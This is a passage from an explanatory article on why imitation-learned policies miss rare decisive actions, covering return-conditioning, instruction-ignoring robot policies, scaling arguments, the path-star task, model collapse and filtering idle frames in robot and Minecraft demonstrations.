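In *Latent Plans for Task-Agnostic Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a high-level policy selects a plan for the next several steps, and a low-level policy turns it into actions. As with waypoints, this makes decisive moments less rare among the high-level policy's choices. With two-second plans, pulling away at the traffic light is one choice in 20 instead of one in 400, but the high-level policy can still choose to wait every time.

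The same paper describes a weakness of relabeling. If every goal in the training data is one the robot reached, the model will underestimate how far away an unreachable goal is. The researchers therefore added examples of goals the robot did not reach.

### Asking for a high score

The goal can also be a number. A return-conditioned policy learns to predict the action from the situation and the total reward that followed. When it acts, someone sets the reward input to a high value. The policy can therefore learn from good and bad recordings together. *RvS* (2021) found that a simple network trained this way, on goals or rewards, could match more complicated reinforcement learning methods.

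However, a high score can be due to luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show this with a choice between a safe action that always pays 1 and gambles whose payoffs vary. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. The recordings contain each action equally often. Among recordings that ended with a payoff of 1, two thirds therefore used the safe action and one third used the gamble. A policy asked for 1 copies those proportions and earns

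(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

on average, however much data it has. The recordings with a payoff of 1 leave out the times when the same gamble lost. A driver who runs a red light and arrives early would mislead a policy in the same way.

In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, a return-conditioned policy won about 57% of games at best. Increasing the training data from 5% to 100% of five million frames didn't help. Paster and colleagues then grouped recordings by what the player did, keeping information about random events out of the groups. Conditioning the policy on each group's average return instead raised its win rate to about 81%. They prove that a policy conditioned on an outcome can reliably achieve it only if knowing the outcome doesn't improve predictions of how the environment responds to the policy's actions.

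### When the picture gives the instruction away

Adding a goal to the input doesn't ensure that the policy uses it. In the cupboard example, conditioning on the goal lowers the average log loss at the cupboard by about 0.05 nats. If the cupboard accounts for one frame in 400, the reduction averages only 0.00013 nats per frame over the whole recording, so training does little to make the policy connect the goal to the action.

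Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, argue that robot datasets make this worse. A demonstration can contain hundreds of frames but has only one instruction, and the picture often reveals what it is. If a drawer is in view, the task probably involves opening or closing it. Let H(ℓ | v) be the remaining uncertainty about the instruction ℓ once the policy has seen the image v. Then

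H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the increase in the lowest achievable log loss when the policy ignores the instruction. If the picture almost determines the instruction, a policy that uses only vision is therefore nearly optimal on the recordings. As in the copycat inequality, the shortcut barely raises the training loss.

To measure how uncertain the instruction is once the image is known, the researchers trained a classifier to guess the instruction from a single frame. The uncertainty was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ on LIBERO-Object, a set of ten simulated tasks, and 0.072 on their own pick-and-place dataset, which has 75 instructions. If those 75 instructions were equally likely and the images gave no clue, it would be more than 4.

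Three existing robot policies succeeded on 98% or 99% of attempts at the original LIBERO-Object tasks. When the instructions were reworded, all three still scored at least 90%. But when the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell to 0% for two policies and 1% for the third. High scores on the original and reworded instructions therefore did not show that the policies were following the instructions.

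To fix this, Xu and colleagues propose training the policy in two stages. In the first, the policy learns from images alone which actions are possible. The second stage freezes what the policy has learned and trains a smaller part of the network to select or adjust those actions according to the instruction. Because the first stage has already lowered the vision-only loss as far as it could, the second can improve mainly by using the language.

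This raised success on the changed LIBERO-Object tasks to only 10%. On the more varied pick-and-place dataset, the two-stage policy reached 84% with familiar objects and 56% with new ones, compared with 48% and 38% for π0.5, an earlier robot policy from Physical Intelligence. Without a pretrained model that proposed grasps, the two-stage policy did slightly worse than π0.5, but still much better than a version trained in a single stage.

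These failures seem to conflict with the results for the GR00T policies, which followed a changed instruction in more than 90% of runs. The difference is probably due to the training data. All ten kitchen tasks shared one layout, so the policies couldn't tell the task from the picture and had to use the instruction. Results for another policy, OpenVLA, fit this explanation. It failed every changed task on LIBERO-Object, but Jang and colleagues cite a study in which it completed 97% of changed tasks in the shared kitchen. The comparison is imperfect because the kitchen instructions came from the training data, but it suggests that demonstrations need to show people doing different things in the same scene, depending on their goal.

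### Robots that act without a task

In the kitchen experiment, Jang and colleagues mainly wanted to know what a robot does without a usable task. They tested six trained policies from 200 starting positions. The instruction was either blank, "do something" or "xxx". They counted a robot as holding still if it touched nothing, completed nothing and kept its arm within 5 cm of where it started.

None of the six policies ever held still. With an empty instruction, five of them completed one of the kitchen's tasks in between 30.5% and 94.0% of runs. The sixth, SmolVLA, completed a task in only 2.5%, but it touched the stove first in 198 of 200 runs. When given impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese", the two GR00T policies always started moving, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of runs. So the instruction determined which task the policies did, but not whether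 they acted.

Jang and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations. Each one starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some datasets also leave out steps in which the robot doesn't move. The policies therefore have no examples in which the right response to an instruction is to do nothing.

They tried three fixes:

- Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction never made any of the policies hold still. Three of them completed more unrequested tasks than before, and SmolVLA's success on real instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%.
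- A check before the first movement compared the policy's planned actions with those it would plan for an empty instruction, and stopped the arm if they were nearly the same. For five policies, this held the robot still in at least 96% of runs without a task and wrongly stopped at most 5% of real ones. For π0.5, it let through 34% of the runs with "xxx" and cut success on real instructions from 96.0% to 73.5%.
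- Further training of a GR00T policy replaced 15% of the instructions with empty, vague or random text and made holding still the correct action. The researchers did this three times with different random seeds. None of the resulting policies completed a task in 1,800 runs without one, but only one kept its arm reliably in place. The other two often let it drift more than 5 cm.

The additional training did not change how the policies responded to instructions that named an object missing from the kitchen. All three policies started moving every time, and they completed some other task in 66% to 70% of runs, about as often as the policy without that training. They had learned to recognize text that didn't look like an instruction, but not to check whether the task was possible.

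## The view that more data and larger models will reach the rare action

The fourth view is that the ordinary loss is sufficient, given more data, a larger network and longer training. Under ideal conditions, only an exact copy of the demonstrator reaches the lowest possible loss, so further training should move a policy that never presses the throttle toward one that does.

The copycat inequality shows how this could work at the red light. The copycat has a lower training loss than a policy that pulls away at the green light but is off by 0.06 on every frame. If more recordings and a larger network cut that policy's error to less than 0.05 per frame, its loss drops below the copycat's 0.0025, and training selects it without anyone having to find the decisive frame first.

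### The last bits of the loss

The best-known argument for this view comes from Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3. The essay follows a model's loss during training, measured in bits per character. The loss starts at 8 bits. It falls to about 5 when the model learns how often letters and spaces occur, to 3 or 4 when it learns to spell, and below 3 when it learns which words occur together. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense.

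After that, each improvement is smaller and takes longer, because the remaining errors are rare and depend on text further back. One of Branwen's examples is a 73-character sentence about a woman named Janelle eating ice cream. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random loses one bit on that choice, or about 0.014 bits per character. Describing someone as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead raises the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. People can predict English text at about 0.7 bits per character, and Branwen argues that the gap between a model and a person consists of errors like these.

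The essay compares this to a human life. Almost everyone can pick up a mug or walk down stairs, and such actions make up most of what people do. People differ more in their rare choices, and a single bad decision among millions can put someone in prison or kill them. A small improvement in average decision quality can therefore matter a lot if it comes from improving those rare decisions.

Branwen accepts the premise of loss reweighting, that an average hides the rare errors that matter most, but expects further training to reduce those errors. Once a model has learned the common patterns, the rare errors are all that is left in the loss, so further training can lower the loss only by reducing them.

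The essay also explains why training should eventually stop favoring shortcuts. A network can memorize some sums more easily than it can learn to add, but it can't memorize every sum on the internet, so with enough data, learning to add becomes easier. This part of the argument doesn't apply to the red light. The copycat is wrong on one frame in 400 however many recordings there are, so more data doesn't make it a worse predictor. Scaling can help there only by making the better policy more accurate.

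Branwen also worried that there might not be enough text in the world to teach the rarest patterns, or that a model might keep absorbing surface detail without ever learning to reason. After GPT-3's results, Branwen concluded that these worries were mostly unfounded, but admits in the essay that nobody could predict which abilities a given drop in loss would bring.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

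Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turn a similar idea into a formula. They suppose that prediction requires a long list of separate skills, that a network either has a skill or lacks it, and that each example needs only one. If the skills are numbered from the most common to the rarest, an example needs skill k with probability

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

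where α sets how quickly the skills get rarer, and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose also that a network learns a skill once its training data contain τ examples of it. With D examples in total, it then learns every skill for which D × pₖ is at least τ.

For a small example, take α = 1, which gives pₖ = 0.608/k², and let τ be 100.

| Training examples | Skills learned | Share of examples that need a missing skill |
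|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 77 | 0.78% |
| 100 million | 779 | 0.078% |

Skill number 500 comes up once in about 411,000 examples. A million examples would include it two or three times, but the network would need about 41 million to learn it. Until then, the network fails any task that depends on that skill, even though the other 499 skills account for almost all of its loss. The order in which the network learns skills depends only on how often each one helps with prediction, regardless of the consequences of lacking it.

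Under the formula, the data needed are τ/pₖ, so an action that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many examples. Collecting data in which the action is ten times more common reduces the requirement by the same factor. According to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which applies the same model to repeated passes over a corpus, repetition doesn't add rare skills because the threshold depends on the number of distinct examples. A robot that has to learn a task from 12 to 200 demonstrations may never reach the threshold for an action that appears in only a few of them.

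Michaud and colleagues tested the model on artificial data with 500 subtasks of decreasing frequency. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, the loss on a few tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it fell gradually over several sizes. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that all skills are all-or-nothing, and note that some skills may depend on others.

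Later work supports parts of the model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts how the loss falls as networks grow, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with more training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study in which Kangaslahti and colleagues split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found sudden improvements that were not visible in the average loss.

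### A choice that more data did not teach

The scaling argument rests on the assumption that a model will learn to make a decisive choice if the data contain it often enough. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task where this didn't happen. The model gets a star-shaped graph, in which several branches lead out from a central node, and has to write the path from the center to a given endpoint.

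*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) gives a small example with three branches leading from node 4. One goes through 8 and 2 to 7, another through 9 and 1 to 3, and another through 5 and 10 to 6. The model is given the nine links in random order, along with the start, 4, and the target, 7. The correct answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. The numbers are arbitrary labels that change from graph to graph, so the model has to follow the links.

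The model's only real decision comes right after 4, when it could go to 8, 9 or 5. Working backward makes the choice easy. The only link to 7 comes from 2, and the only link to 2 comes from 8, which is next to the start.

The difficulty comes from teacher forcing, which *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes as the implicit standard for training language models. Teacher forcing gives the model the correct earlier tokens during training, so when it predicts 2, it already has 4 and 8 and only needs to find the link that starts at 8. To predict 7, it finds the link that starts at 2. It can do both without knowing the target. Only predicting 8 requires the model to trace the branch back from 7.

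Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the lookup, the later tokens no longer help it learn to trace a branch backward. It has to learn that from one token per graph, which it gets right only if every step of the tracing is right. If tracing takes five operations, with ten candidates for each, there are 100,000 combinations, and nearly all of them do no better than chance. More graphs of the same kind don't help, because the lookup works on all of them.

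The researchers trained several networks on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model from 2019, wrote the correct path when each path had five nodes. In the "first choice only" row, the model had to write only the first node after the start.

| Training method | 2 branches | 5 branches | 10 branches | 20 branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
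| Guessing a branch at random | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Ordinary training | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| Training on the first choice only | 50.2% | 18.9% | 10.4% | 4.5% |
| Training without the supplied answer tokens | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| Training to write the path backward | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The results are also a problem for loss reweighting. Training on the first choice alone gives the decisive step all the weight, and the model's accuracy was still no better than chance. Frydenlund got the same result with two million graphs and a smaller network.

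Compounding errors don't explain the failure either. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave GPT-2 Large a randomly chosen first branch, it followed that branch to the end more than 99% of the time on graphs with up to ten branches. The model's difficulty was therefore in choosing the correct first branch.

Training didn't find the solution, and the mistake would be visible in the average loss on new graphs. With five branches, even a model that guesses evenly among them has a loss of log 5, or 1.6 nats, on the first choice. Averaged over the five tokens of the path, that is 0.32 nats, about ninety times the divergence of 0.0036 nats that was enough to almost erase a rare action.

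The last two rows show that the task is not hard. Writing the path backward turns every step into a lookup. Replacing the supplied answer tokens with placeholders during training makes the model work out the whole path from the graph. With this method, GPT-2 Large learned the last nodes first and worked back toward the start, but networks trained from scratch mostly failed to learn.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem affects tasks such as writing a story, where the author has to plan the resolution before describing the conflict. They didn't test this or very large models, and they say it is unclear whether ordinary text causes the same failure.

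### More varied data instead of more of the same

In experiments from 2024, Frydenlund traced part of the difficulty to how the task presents the graph. When the question came before the graph and the links of each branch stayed in order, an ordinary language model learned the task in every trial, on graphs with two to five branches. This version may be too easy, since the model can find the answer by counting back a fixed number of positions from the target.

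A different kind of network, in which every position has access to all the others, learned the task with fully shuffled links in at least 10 of 11 trials. It did best when its training data paired the same graph with different targets. The robot policies that followed their instructions had similar training data, with many tasks in one kitchen. Ordinary language models still failed with fully shuffled links, although Frydenlund proved that they could represent the solution.

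Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then got ordinary language models to learn the shuffled version. Simply adding data was not enough. Even with 100 million training samples, generated fresh during training, the models could not learn graphs of only nine nodes. But several small changes to the training worked on small graphs:

- hiding or replacing some of the supplied answer tokens
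- choosing the target from anywhere along the branch, instead of always from its end
- mixing graphs with different path lengths
- training on trees, then testing on stars
- making the model rank all the coming tokens, instead of predicting only the next one

Frydenlund argues that each change works because it lets the model learn the task in parts. In the example with node 4, the model has to trace back one link to find the 8 if the target is 2, and two links if the target is 7. A model that has learned the shorter problem has less left to learn for the longer one. Varying the targets or the lengths doesn't block the lookup, so the lookup can't be the whole cause of the failure.

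None of these changes worked reliably on larger graphs. In the setup closest to the original, varying the target succeeded in only 3 of 20 trials. Frydenlund also had models match the first node of each branch to its last node before writing the path. Some models could name the correct first node but still couldn't find where its branch ended, which suggests that the hard part is reconstructing the branch, not choosing it.

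Other researchers changed the training text or the target. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, copied a later part of the path and inserted it just after the start node, between special markers. On paths of five nodes, accuracy rose to 100% from 50% with 2 branches, 20% with 5 and 5% with 20, even when the model wrote the path in the ordinary way. On a longer path with two branches, accuracy stayed near 50% when the model wrote in the ordinary way, and reached 91% only when it first wrote a subgoal for itself. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) used an extra training target similar to Frydenlund's ranking. Its model was perfect on a graph with five branches, where ordinary training and two methods that predict several tokens at once all failed.

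Bachmann and Nagarajan's result still holds for the original setup. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls that setup a textbook adversarial example for next-token learning and attributes the failure to optimization, since enough data and a suitable network are available. For the scaling view, the important difference is between more data and more varied data. A large collection of human writing probably contains easier versions of most problems, but a hundred million graphs of one shape contain no easier versions of the graph problem. Similarly, extra laps of the same racetrack didn't teach Ross and colleagues' policy to recover from mistakes.

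The path-star failure is not a limit on current language models. Models in late 2026 solve open problems in mathematics and complete software projects that would take a skilled person at least a day, and both depend on choosing the right approach early. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) reviews evidence that even models trained only to predict the next token plan several tokens ahead internally. Current models can also reason in writing before they answer. A model that first writes 7, 2, 8, 4 in its notes only has to reverse the list, so the hard choice becomes a series of lookups.

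But these achievements don't prove that imitation on a larger scale is sufficient, because developers also train current models with reinforcement learning.

### Whether abilities follow the average loss

People who hold the scaling view expect abilities to improve as the loss falls. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked this on 46 language tasks from an earlier study. Performance followed the loss smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, it got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern or showed no trend. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which training data looked better.

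The 39% figure measures how often researchers can forecast an ability, not how often scaling produces it. Sudden jumps in performance on a task are hard to forecast, but the larger models do learn the task. Michaud and colleagues would also expect such jumps when a task depends on a single rare skill. Tasks on which larger models do worse are a more serious problem for the scaling view.

Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers score the tests. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. With the usual format, in which the model picks a letter, the amount of computing used in training explained 28% of the variation in loss. That share rose to 61% when they scored the full text of each answer along with its letter, while accuracy hardly changed.

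Held and colleagues also trained 255 models on three datasets to test whether scaling helps all kinds of text equally. With one dataset, the loss on humanities questions started 29% worse than on science and mathematics questions, and the gap narrowed to less than 5% as training compute increased a hundredfold. With another dataset, it narrowed only from 21% to 12%. For regional varieties of English, some gaps narrowed, some widened and some stayed the same. Models improved faster on the English of regions with more English-speaking internet users, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84.

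This fits the idea that models learn common material first, and suggests that rarer material doesn't catch up automatically. But the evidence is indirect, because a regional variety of English is a whole category of text, while a decisive action may be a single step in an ordinary text.

Hu, Pan and colleagues tested whether the average loss leaves out useful information in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). They trained a network to forecast a language model's accuracy on 66 tasks, using data from the first 20% of the model's training to predict the rest. The data included the model's past accuracy and the probabilities it gave to 256,000 individual tokens. The network's forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 points for the standard formula, which uses only the average loss. The formula was less accurate even though the researchers gave it the true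 future loss.

Much of that improvement came from giving the network past accuracy as an input. On eight of ten common benchmarks, a version given no losses forecast better than one given the average loss. The version given individual token probabilities beat both on all ten. So the details that averaging removes do help predict what a model will be able to do, although the gain on most benchmarks was less than half a percentage point.

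### Coverage compared with loss

A model covers an action if it gives the action a reasonable probability wherever the demonstrator might take it. Chen, Huang and colleagues showed that a model's coverage can get worse while its loss improves. On the path-star task, by contrast, the loss is high but coverage is good.

| | Rare action, copied at a hundredth of its frequency | Path-star task, guessing among five branches |
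|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the demonstrator | 0.0036 nats per step | 1.6 nats per path |
| Probability of the right action | 0.001% | 20% |
| Chance of at least one success in ten attempts | 0.01% | 89% |

The second model is more useful if someone can check its answers, even though its divergence is far worse. Ten attempts will usually include a correct path, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. Repeated attempts and reinforcement learning won't help the first model much, because it hardly ever produces the action.

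How people use the system determines which measure matters more. A program that searches for a mathematical proof can make thousands of attempts and keep one that passes a check, so coverage may be enough. A self-driving car at a junction gets only one attempt, so it needs to give the right action a high probability.

### Training on a model's own output

People have written a limited amount of text, so developers also train models on text that other models produced. This can eliminate rare actions. Suppose a model takes an action with probability 0.001. Someone collects 1,000 of its outputs and trains a second model to match their frequencies, then collects 1,000 outputs from the second model to train a third, and so on. The chance that the action has disappeared is 37% after one round, 73% after five and 84% after ten. Once the action is missing from a training set, no later model can learn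 it from the outputs. Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse.

The usual ways of generating text can make rare actions disappear from the training data faster. Many systems sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely choices even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the system squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. An action's probability can then fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million. A single round of training on such output would almost certainly remove the action.

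Keeping some of the original demonstrations in every training set limits how far the rare action's share can fall. If they make up half of each set, and the action appears in them at its usual rate, its overall share can't drop below half of what it was.

Selecting which outputs to train on can even reverse the loss. Suppose a model takes a decisive action in 1% of its runs and can't succeed without it. If developers keep only the successful runs, every run in the new training set contains the action. As with reinforcement learning, though, this works only if the model already takes the action sometimes and the developers can recognize success.

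## Whether copied pauses cause the failure or mark the decisive moment

Besides choosing which runs to train on, developers can change what a policy copies by cutting frames out of the runs. Cutting idle frames, in which the demonstrator does nothing, should help if a policy freezes because it has copied too many of them. But people often pause for a reason, such as a red light or a difficult next movement, and a policy trained without the pauses may do worse at those moments.

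### What deleting idle frames does to a policy

Deleting idle frames is loss reweighting with a weight of zero, a more extreme version of what FrameSkip does when it samples low-scoring frames less often. Because the weight depends on the action, deletion changes the best possible policy even with unlimited data. For any action a other than idling, the probability becomes

π(a | o) = π*(a | o) / (1 − π*(idle | o))

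where π* is the demonstrator. In the example of the button on an unchanging screen, deletion raises the probability of pressing from 0.049 to 1, so the policy presses at once.

At the red light, the driver idles on every frame, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The shortened recording contains no red light, so the policy has no example of what to do at one. It will probably drive off, because in every remaining frame that starts from a standstill, the driver presses the throttle. Deleting idle frames is therefore safe only where the wait has no purpose.

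### Four policies on a low-cost arm

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, compared four imitation policies on a robot arm that costs a few hundred dollars in parts. The task was to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket, ignoring two red balls. All four policies predict a sequence of actions at a time, at 30 actions per second:

- ACT, trained from scratch, predicts 100 actions and carries them all out.
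- Diffusion Policy, also trained from scratch, generates 48 actions by gradually removing noise from a random sequence. The arm carries out the first 24.
- SmolVLA is a small vision-language-action model, pretrained on robot recordings that its users shared. It predicts 50 actions.
- π0.5, the robot policy from Physical Intelligence, had much more pretraining on many kinds of robot. It also predicts 50 actions.

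One person recorded the demonstrations, which lasted 17 seconds on average. Cowling trained each policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 of them, usually several times with different random seeds, and tested the trained policies on ten fixed arrangements of the balls. An attempt counted as successful if the green ball was in the basket within 30 seconds. The study took 1,340 attempts, 1,070 of them in the main comparison.

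| Policy | 12 demos | 25 demos | 50 demos | 100 demos | 200 demos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5 | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0/20 | 1/20 | 0/20 | 0/30 | 2/20 |
| Diffusion Policy, opening pause cut | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

ACT's rise from 1 success to 37 is good evidence that more data is enough. Joint and camera recordings also show where each policy failed. The next table combines all training set sizes and includes some extra arrangements for ACT.

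| Policy | Attempts | Started moving | Reached the ball | Carried it | Delivered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 300 | 300 | 208 | 157 | 150 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 200 | 177 | 135 | 130 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 106 | 75 | 58 | 56 |
| Diffusion Policy | 110 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Diffusion Policy, opening pause cut | 150 | 135 | 80 | 55 | 49 |

With more data, ACT's failures moved later in the task and then mostly disappeared. When trained on 12 demonstrations, it always moved, but in 47 of 60 attempts it closed the gripper without ever having the ball between the jaws. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but often lost its grip. With 100 or 200, it reached the ball in 119 of 120 attempts and delivered nearly every ball it carried.

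π0.5 had trouble with the grasp. From 25 demonstrations onward, it reached the ball in at least 37 of every 40 attempts but carried it in only 28 to 31. Once any of these policies had the ball securely, it rarely failed. The decisive actions were setting off, getting the gripper to the ball and holding on, and different policies missed different ones.

### Arms that never set off

SmolVLA never started in 94 of 200 attempts, and Diffusion Policy never started in 106 of 110. The motors were working, but the commands kept the arm near its starting position.

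The failures may have come from the pause at the start of each demonstration, before the operator moved. These pauses had a median length of 2.8 seconds and made up 17.4% of all frames. Cowling cut them and retrained Diffusion Policy with the same settings. It then failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts, and nine of those failures came from the models trained on 12 demonstrations. The trimmed models ran on different days from the untrimmed ones and did not always have the same random seeds. But a new untrimmed model, tested alongside the trimmed ones, failed to start in 9 of 10 attempts, so a change in the equipment probably does not explain the improvement.

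Cowling cites a report that OpenVLA also froze during tests until its developers filtered nearly motionless actions out of its training data.

However, ACT and π0.5 learned from the same untrimmed demonstrations and started in all 610 of their attempts. These include 110 attempts by a version of π0.5 with only 0.07% of its weights adjusted, which delivered the ball just four times.

Cowling considers whether the difference lies in how far ahead each policy predicts. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds ahead, which is shorter than the typical opening pause, so the correct prediction for the earliest frames is to do nothing. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds ahead, so most of its training examples from the starting position include the departure. This explanation fits three policies but not π0.5, which predicts no further ahead than SmolVLA and never froze.

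Simple copying doesn't fully explain the frozen arms either. Suppose a pause lasts 84 frames, about the median length, and every frame looks the same. In 61 of those frames, the operator stays still for at least the next 24 steps, the number Diffusion Policy carries out before predicting again. If the policy sampled its predictions in these proportions, 27% of them would include some movement. It makes about 37 predictions in 30 seconds, so it would stay still throughout in fewer than one attempt in 100,000. The real policy did so in 96% of attempts, so it exaggerated the pauses. One possible reason, given by Lazzati and colleagues, is that diffusion policies rarely produce clearly separate alternatives. The more common "stay" may therefore have displaced "go", though Cowling's experiments did not test this.

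ACT reproduced the pauses more faithfully. On average, a frame from a 2.8-second pause comes 1.4 seconds before the movement. ACT's median start time was 0.6 seconds when trained on 12 demonstrations and 1.3 seconds when trained on 200, so with more data it learned to pause for about the right time.

The study covered only one task, one arm and one operator. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so models with 200 demonstrations went over each frame about 17 times less often than models with 12, and some of them may have needed longer training. The study therefore can't establish whether π0.5 had stopped benefiting from more data. Results from ten attempts were also unreliable. When Cowling tested the same model twice, the number of successes changed by two on average. Even with 40 attempts each, two results have to differ by about 25 percentage points to be clearly distinct.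 But the difference between starting in 4% and 90% of attempts is far larger than this noise.

### Pauses before difficult movements

The opening pause on the low-cost arm had no use, but pauses in the middle of a task can show where the task is hard. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) observed that skilled demonstrators often slow down or stop just before a difficult maneuver, such as grasping a glass or inserting a plug. Policies trained on recordings of these demonstrations stop in the same places and may not start again.

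The researchers trained a policy on nine simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, using 214 to 616 human demonstrations per task. They defined idling as a period in which the joints hardly moved, and found it in 84.9% of the policy's failed attempts. The share was 22.3% for a diffusion policy, so the problem depends heavily on the kind of policy.

A robot could idle because it keeps switching between plans or because it keeps making the same prediction. Chen and colleagues sampled several actions at each moment and measured how much they varied. The variance while the robot idled was about one-sixth of the variance at other times, which suggests that the robot was repeating the same prediction. If the predicted movement is tiny, the next image is almost identical, and the policy predicts the same tiny movement again.

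Their remedy was to nudge the robot out of this loop. When a program detects idling, it replaces the policy's command with

command = 0.6 × current joint positions + 0.4 × starting joint positions

This sends the arms part of the way back to where they began. The policy then takes over again from a slightly different position, where it may predict a real movement. The method needs no further training or human help.

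Across the nine tasks, nudging raised the success rate by 4.4 percentage points on average, and by almost 10 points on a task of putting fruit in a bowl. It worked better than adding random noise to the actions or choosing unfamiliar actions. It helped less with insertion tasks, where objects often ended up in positions far from anything in the demonstrations.

The gain is modest compared with the 84.9%. If the original policy failed in at least about one attempt in ten, nudging rescued less than half of the attempts that idled and failed. Something else probably also went wrong in many of those attempts. For example, a robot may stop moving after it drops the glass, in which case the failure causes the idling.

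### Why filtering the pauses can hurt

If idling were the main cause of failure, removing it should have raised success more. Chen and colleagues also tried to remove it by deleting the smallest actions from the demonstrations and having the robot carry out 40 steps of each prediction, instead of 20, before looking again. Only 3.5% of the remaining failures then contained idling, but success often fell, even after they tried various cutoffs for what counted as a small action.

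Their explanation is that people make small movements when they need precision. A filter that deletes small actions therefore deletes many examples of lining up the gripper or easing a plug into its socket. Carrying out more steps without a new observation probably also made precise work harder. The reported comparison changed both at once, so it doesn't show how much harm the filter did by itself.

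A filter also can't help when the training data contain no pauses. Chen and colleagues tested a real three-fingered hand that had to pick up a connector and plug it in. Its policy had learned from a million simulated runs by an expert that was trained with reinforcement learning and never paused, yet 90% of the policy's failures on the real hand contained idling. The researchers attribute this to differences between simulation and reality, and to details that the cameras couldn't resolve. Lifting the arm by 5 cm whenever it idled raised the success rate by 15 points with one connector and 35 with another (three and seven more successes in 20 trials).

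Idling can also show where a policy needs practice, without anyone having labeled those places. Chen and colleagues had already trained a policy on the successes from 5,000 of its own attempts per task. Another 250 ordinary attempts hardly improved it, but it did improve when those attempts included nudges and training also made the actions that led to idling in failed attempts less likely. In a separate test over two rounds of training, penalizing those actions added about three percentage points compared with only copying the successful attempts.

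### Idle players in Minecraft

Games have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy on about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos. The policy uses a virtual mouse and keyboard and chooses 20 actions a second. The most common human action, at 35% of the total, was to touch neither. Players were waiting for something in the game, pausing between actions or, the researchers suggest, taking a break to get a glass of water.

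They compared training on all the frames with training after removing every idle frame, only runs of at least 3 idle frames, or only runs of at least 21. Filtering generally helped, and the policy made more of every kind of item they counted. Removing runs of 3 or more worked slightly better than the other two filters. A run of one or two frames lasts at most a tenth of a second, so many of those frames may be a normal part of using a mouse and keyboard. Removing every idle frame had looked best in early experiments, and the researchers found the better setting only after training their largest models. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020) describes an earlier agent whose training data also excluded every example in which the player did nothing.

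Removing idle frames can't make a rare action common, though. If a third of the frames are idle, deleting them makes every other action only one and a half times as frequent. In Baker and colleagues' tests, experienced players made 5.44 crafting tables per hour, while the trained policy made 0.19. A crafting table takes a skilled player about 970 consecutive actions and is needed for most of the game's later tools.

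Changing the training data had a much larger effect. Further training on recordings of people building a house in their first ten minutes of play, when crafting is common, led to 213 times as many crafting tables. In a test with smaller models, policies began making the tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of play.

### When waiting is the right action

In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) filtered idle frames in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft. Their demonstrators were agents trained with reinforcement learning, and about half of their actions did nothing. Nearly half of those idle actions came while the character was asleep, but some waits were tactical, such as standing behind a stone until a skeleton stopped shooting arrows.

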